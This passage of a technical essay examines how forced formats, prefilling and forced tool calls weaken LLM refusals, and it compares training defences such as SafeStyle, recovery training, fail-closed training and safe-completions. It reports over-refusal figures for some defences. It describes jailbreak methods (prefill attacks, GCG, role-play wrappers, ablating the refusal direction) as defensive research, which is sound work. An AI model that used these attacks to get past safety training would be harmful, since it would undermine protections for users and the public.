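For refusals, that improvement could backfire. Imagine a form with a free-text summary followed by a compulsory rating, and a model that declines in the summary 60% of the time. After declining, it adds the rating only 10% of the time unless the decoder forces it to. After complying, it adds the rating 90% of the time. Ordinary constrained decoding keeps the 60% of summaries that decline and forces a rating after each. Grammar-aligned decoding favours forms that the model would have completed by itself,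 so the share that decline falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%$$

These numbers are invented too, but they show that a decoder more faithful to the model's probabilities isn't necessarily safer.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost quality by separating the task from the formatting. The model either answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, or reasoned before writing the formatted answer. Qwen3-8B's writing quality fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 6.1 when it did the formatting in a second step.

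If the first step had no required format, the model would also have room to refuse. But the second step would have to fit that refusal into the schema, so the schema would still need a place for it.

### How vendors let a refusal out of the schema

Commercial services avoid part of the problem by letting a refusal bypass the schema. When OpenAI launched structured outputs in 2024, it added a separate refusal value to the response so that a developer's program can tell a refusal from a completed form. According to OpenAI's current guide, the refusal has its own field because it may not follow the schema. With this option, a model given the landlord's form can refuse to fill it in, so refusal training becomes useful again.

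The refusal field is for requests that the model declines on safety grounds. OpenAI separately warns that the model can hallucinate when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it will always try to follow the schema. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 declined reliably when the schema left room to decline, but an instruction didn't help when the schema left no room.

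Technical limits can encourage developers to write schemas that leave no room for a refusal. OpenAI makes every field compulsory, so a developer who wants an optional one has to allow an empty value explicitly. Anthropic permits up to 24 optional fields across a request and up to 16 that accept more than one type of value, such as text or nothing. It also recommends making fields compulsory to simplify schemas that are too complex to process. A developer who follows this advice without adding an escape value could create the kind of form on which GPT-5.5 invented answers.

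Anthropic's service lets a refusal override the schema and labels the response as a refusal. It still charges for the tokens and reports the request as successful, so a program that checks only for errors could try to read the refusal as a completed form. The grammar that enforces the schema doesn't apply to the model's reasoning, so the model can consider whether a request is harmful before it starts on the form.

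A safety classifier outside the model can stop a harmful answer even when the schema has no place for a refusal, because the classifier doesn't have to write in the required format. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, which can decline a request and report the policy area. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) distinguish refusals that come before any output from those that interrupt a response partway. In OpenAI's simpler JSON mode, a content filter can also stop the output before the object is complete.

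All of this describes how a refusal reaches the developer, but not how often these models refuse harmful requests under a schema. A way to refuse outside the schema helps only if the model uses it or a classifier intervenes.

### The end of prefilling and forced tool calls

Vendors have also removed some of the controls that let developers dictate how a response starts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 no longer accept prefilled responses and now return an error, according to *Model Migration Guide*, which appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own instructions. In a developer's post, *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complains that there was no transition period.

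ProAndMax wrote a tool that converts the old prefills into instructions to begin the response the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to replace prefilling with instructions. The opening is then requested rather than forced, so the model's training again influences whether the model writes it.

OpenAI doesn't allow prefilling either. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee and core contributor to its structured outputs, wrote in a forum comment that the company had disabled it "for safety" even though customers like the control it gives them. He called prefilling a known jailbreak method that no model resists perfectly, and urged Anthropic to disable it too. A reply defended Anthropic, which then allowed prefilling, arguing that its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and responses, could withstand it. Neither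 comment is an official statement.

With a related control, forced tool use, developers could once require Claude to make a tool call instead of replying in text. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run software, such as a flight search. According to Anthropic's older documentation, the service forced the call by prefilling the start of the response, which also prevented the model from writing out any reasoning first. Forced tool use therefore removed the usual place for a refusal, much as an ordinary prefill does.

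Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Fable 5 accepted forced tool calls and Fable 5.1 does not. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and applied the same restriction to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later that month, and to Fable 5.2, released in November. Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls, according to a set of worked examples Anthropic wrote for developers.

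The reason may be technical. According to LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests to many vendors' models, Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, and a forced call would skip this step. This is a third party's account, but it fits Anthropic's older rule against combining forced calls with extended reasoning.

Anthropic now tells developers to let the model choose whether to call a tool and to enforce the schema only on the contents of the call. Whatever the reason for the change, the model has more room to refuse, because it can decline a harmful request in text instead of calling the tool.

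These restrictions apply only to models that a vendor runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still enforce any schema or write any opening for its response.

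## Training methods that separate format obedience from content judgement

According to the third answer, obeying a format and judging content are separate decisions, and a model confuses them only if its training contains no examples that distinguish them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 harmless requests for lists, each answered with a good list. Two rules fit these examples equally well: answer every request for a list, or answer only the harmless ones. Adding a few harmful requests for lists, each followed by a refusal, would contradict the first rule.

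If this is right, the damage Xiao and colleagues found came from a gap in the training data. In the formula from the competition case, format training could raise $f$, the probability of obeying the format rule, almost to 1 without lowering $r_1$, the probability of refusing while obeying it.

Older models may also have learned refusal as a fixed sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and that 72% of them were identical. A model that can refuse only with a fixed sentence has to break the format to refuse. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, which should make their refusals easier to fit into a list or a JSON field.

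AlphaAlign's reward for refusing gives this view some support, but only for a format its developers chose. A method that separates the two decisions should also work on formats it wasn't trained on, and against adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks after seeing the model's responses. It shouldn't work by making the model refuse harmless requests or ignore harmless format rules.

### Harmful requests in the practised style

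SafeStyle adds 50 refusals in the style being trained to the 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Xiao and colleagues adapted the refusals from an existing safety dataset and chose this design through experiments. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on lists, safety examples in other styles also lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but when they trained it on poems, only safety examples that asked for poems fully preserved its refusals. Adding more than 50 examples lowered the ASR further, but the model improved less at the style.

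They compared SafeStyle with five other defences. Two used safety examples without the exact style wording, either in their original form or reworded to resemble the fine-tuning data. Of the other three, one froze the layers most involved in safety, one limited changes to the first few tokens, and one added a safety instruction to the prompt after training. The table shows results for legal documents, the most damaging style, and leaves out the prompt-based defence. The first number in each cell is the change in ASR, in percentage points. The second is the change in the quality score for that style, based on comparisons with GPT-4o's answers.

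| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +70.5 / +29.1 | +56.7 / +19.7 | +43.7 / +3.1 |
| Safety examples, original wording | +44.5 / +29.8 | +9.6 / +17.3 | +5.8 / +4.2 |
| Safety examples, reworded | +43.6 / +30.4 | +8.6 / +17.0 | +4.6 / +4.3 |
| Frozen safety layers | +72.1 / +30.0 | +31.8 / +18.0 | +43.6 / +4.1 |
| Limits on early tokens | +2.3 / +11.5 | −6.5 / +14.2 | −3.0 / −2.6 |
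| SafeStyle | −6.4 / +29.7 | −8.6 / +16.4 | −4.7 / +3.5 |

The Qwen results are the best evidence for the third view. Training on general refusals still left a rise of 44.5 points, but training on refusals of requests for legal documents eliminated it. The model also learned legal style about as well as it did with no defence. Rewording the safety examples to loosely resemble the training data added almost no benefit, so the exact style wording seems to matter.

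SafeStyle had the lowest ASR in 23 of 24 combinations of model and training data, which included the six styles and two ordinary instruction sets. Across the 18 combinations of model and style, the average gain in quality score was only slightly smaller with SafeStyle (8.2 points) than with no defence (8.7), and SafeStyle did better in half of them. The largest drop was for Qwen on Shakespearean English, where the gain fell from 12.2 points to 6.5.

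The test on other styles gives little reason to think that matching the style protects a model in styles it wasn't trained on. After legal training with SafeStyle, Llama's ASR fell by 0.9 points on the original requests and by an average of 1.5 points across six styles. But those figures also stayed within two points of their starting values with each of the five other defences.

None of these experiments used strict, checkable rules. ASR also counts a refusal in a plain sentence the same as a refusal written as a list, so the results don't show whether the models refused within the format or abandoned it. Xiao and colleagues designed SafeStyle for developers who weaken a model's safety by accident. They tested it on a fixed set of harmful requests, not against an attacker who could search for a style missing from the safety examples.

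### Training the model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies for shallow safety alignment. The first trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

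The first term makes the refusal more likely. In half the examples $k$ is 0, so the model refuses from the first word, and in the rest $k$ is between 1 and 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to change its ordinary behaviour as little as possible. The experiment used $\alpha = 0.2$ and 256 harmful examples.

Ordinary safety data lack examples of this kind. The table shows how well several attacks worked before and after the training.

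| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

GCG is an automated search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The gains are largest for prefilling, the attack that the training imitates. In the terms used earlier, recovery training greatly raises $r_1$ for a forced harmful opening, so a format that only dictates the first words of a response should do less damage. The experiment didn't test a JSON schema or any other format.

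Qi and colleagues found that recovery training reduced quality only slightly, with the model's win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Coalson and Hong (2026) later found much larger losses in two Llama models when they compared recovery training with their own method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Given 50 harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama-2-7B answered 72% before the training and 30% after it. Llama-3-8B fell from 98% to 26%, and its score on MT-Bench, the ten-point conversation test, fell from 6.4 to 3.8. Gemma-2-9B lost nothing on either test, but the average success rate of six jailbreaks against it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

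Part of the damage to the newer models may come from settings that suited Llama 2. But Llama 2 also lost a lot, so a real tendency to refuse too much probably didn't show up in the AlpacaEval results.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues protects a model while someone fine-tunes it on new data. It leaves the data alone and reduces how much each token can change the model. Training multiplies the usual update for token $y_t$ by

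$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as $\pi_\theta$ becomes more confident in a token than $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ was. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

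Suppose fine-tuning has already raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5. If the token is the third in the answer, its weight is about 0.02, and training has almost stopped raising its probability. If it is the thirtieth, its weight is still 0.89.

With this limit, the ten examples that teach a model to see itself as an obedient agent raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 0% to 8.1%, compared with 79.5% under ordinary fine-tuning. The closest any of these studies comes to training a strict format is a harmless task in which the model learned to turn questions into SQL, a database query language whose syntax a program can check. Ordinary fine-tuning on this task raised the ASR from 1.5% to 15.4%, and the limited version raised it to 3.2%. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, scoring 99.1 and 98.5 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers.

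So a model can learn a strict syntax and keep nearly all its refusals, even when the training data contain no harmful requests. But none of the harmful requests in the test asked for SQL, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to one that did. The limit reduced accuracy more on school maths, where the model scored 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the limit on harmful requests in the style used for training. ASR rose by 3 points or less in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, Gemma on Shakespearean English, it rose by 26.7 points, more than with no defence. The limit also reduced how much of the style the models learned. Style quality improved by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 8.7 with no defence. A new style often changes how an answer begins, which is where the limit is strictest. The limit therefore protects refusal partly because the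 model learns less of the format, so these results only weakly support the claim that a model can fully learn both the format and refusal.

### Giving refusal more than one way to work

Coalson and Hong looked for the weakness in the model's internal activity instead of in its first words. Earlier work had identified a direction along which this activity is stronger for requests a model refuses than for requests it answers. When Coalson and Hong removed this direction from Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 2.5% to 92.0%. Six jailbreaks also weakened activity along this direction. They call this arrangement fail-open because the model answers harmful requests when the refusal signal is lost, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails.

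Their fail-closed training tries to build backups. It finds the direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the model now relies on, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far, the training replaces the model's internal activity $h$ on harmful requests with

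$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

On harmless requests, the training removes no directions and keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. Coalson and Hong then removed all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose only to 1%. When the training removed only the latest direction each time, the same test raised the ASR to 97%.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. With recovery training it was 11.1%, and with the best rival method it was 2.1%, which is close enough to 1.6% that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers optimised three of the jailbreaks separately against each defended model, so this was a harder test than SafeStyle has faced.

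The results for prefilling were much less even. The average ASR fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, and on three models it was 5.5% or lower. On Llama-3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though that model best resisted the six prompt-based jailbreaks, with an average of 0.5%. Extra internal signals evidently don't guarantee that a model can recover once someone else has written the start of its response. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need training on prefills.

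The method reduced the models' usefulness less than recovery training did. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.6 to 6.3. Llama-3-8B still answered 92% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, but Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 100% to 76%. The training data included 200 other requests from the same set, which probably improved the results on this test.

Each model wrote the refusals in its own training data. When the researchers substituted answers from another model or dataset, the attack success rate was higher and the model answered fewer harmless requests. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar answers cause much of the damage in fine-tuning, and it suggests that developers who want refusals in JSON should have the model write its own.

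Fail-closed training could plausibly help models refuse harmful requests that demand a specific format. In Llama, choosing an answer letter seemed to compete with starting a refusal, and a second refusal signal might still produce a refusal despite that competition. Coalson and Hong tested encoded requests and requests with the vowels removed, but these disguise the input without restricting the output's format.

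### Giving a reworded request the same refusal

Many jailbreaks wrap a request that the model would normally refuse in a story or extra instructions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train the model to respond as though the wrapping were absent. The model being trained sees the reworded request $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain request $x$ and scores every token of that answer. Training reduces the difference

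$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ the frozen copy. Suppose the story makes an agreeable first word 80% likely, while the frozen copy, looking at the plain request, gives it 0.1%. The difference is then 6.7, and training pushes that word down hard. No one has to write example refusals, because the original model already refuses the plain request.

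The researchers used 100 harmful requests with role-play rewordings. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train other copies to imitate stored refusals. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model separately, and let it make eight series of up to five attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table also shows strict scores on IFEval, which tests compliance with verifiable constraints.

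| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| ASR, supervised | 16.9% | 12.0% | 0% |
| ASR, on-policy | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| IFEval, no defence | 84.3% | 84.1% | 74.1% |
| IFEval, supervised | 45.3% | 76.9% | 10.2% |
| IFEval, on-policy | 68.4% | 76.2% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version almost completely stopped an attacker that had trained against it, which is strong evidence of robustness, at least to this family of role-play attacks. (The paper's main text gives lower ASRs for the supervised version on the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%.)

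The IFEval scores, which measure how well models follow harmless format rules, matter more here. All three models lost between 8 and 16 points. Qwen3-4B lost 15.9 points on IFEval but less than one on maths, and it improved slightly on hard science questions, so it hadn't simply become a worse model. But Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both maths and science. The title's "minimal capability degradation" is therefore fair only when compared with the supervised version.

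This result seems to support the competition view, since strengthening refusal weakened obedience to format, but the third view can also explain it. In every training pair, the frozen copy received a request without its wrapping, which in such attacks can include instructions about the answer, such as how it should begin. The model may have learned to disregard such instructions because training included no harmless requests where they mattered. It might also have started to refuse harmless writing tasks that resembled the role-plays.

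An obvious test would be to add harmless requests with format rules to the training data and give the frozen copy those rules too. If IFEval scores recovered while the ASR stayed near zero, the trade-off would have come from the training data. Han and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and their harmful requests didn't require JSON or other strict formats.

Their method would also need a change to teach refusal within the format. The frozen copy answers a plain request with a plain refusal, so it would push the model out of any schema the user asked for. In a separate experiment on safety warnings, the researchers gave the frozen copy an extra instruction that the other model did not receive. A similar instruction could make the frozen copy refuse inside the schema.

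### Rewarding safe output instead of refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that instead rewards the model for safe and useful answers. OpenAI trained both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 this way, according to its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*.

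The training first teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation sets the safety score $s$ to zero, so the response earns no reward however helpful it is. A minor violation only reduces the reward. A response can get a high helpfulness score $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by helping in some other way, so a refusal that offers other help earns more than a bare one.

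This suits refusals written in the required format because the reward doesn't depend on any particular refusal sentence. The table uses the forged doctor's note example again. Its scores are invented, on the assumption that the helpfulness model rewards output a program can read.

| Response | Format check alone | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged note in valid JSON | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
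| One-sentence apology | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Valid JSON that declines and explains how to get a real note | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The product clearly favours the formatted refusal over the forged note, which a format check alone does not. The model could also fill in some fields and decline others, instead of having to comply with or refuse the whole request.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, except that it failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than the refusal-trained o3 on unclear requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but those two models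 also differ in many other ways.

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On questions about biological risks, judges rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

On malicious requests, the safe-completion model scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the matched refusal-trained model. Some of that gain comes from how the scale works, since a bare refusal automatically gets the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives can get a 3. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, still found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

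The paper reports no tests with strict formats or adaptive attackers, but its main example suggests that a safe reply may not fit a strict format. The user asks for several exact technical values for igniting fireworks from a distance and requests a concise answer. GPT-5 withholds the values and offers safety advice and other help in two bulleted lists. This reply is sensible in free text, but it isn't especially concise and wouldn't fit a schema that accepted only numbers.

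If a schema has no place for declining, every valid answer to a dangerous request could score zero on safety, and the model would earn a reward only by breaking the format. If the developer also multiplied the reward by a format check, every response would score zero, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The model could earn a reward for refusing if the schema included a way to decline, or if the format check accepted refusals outside the schema.
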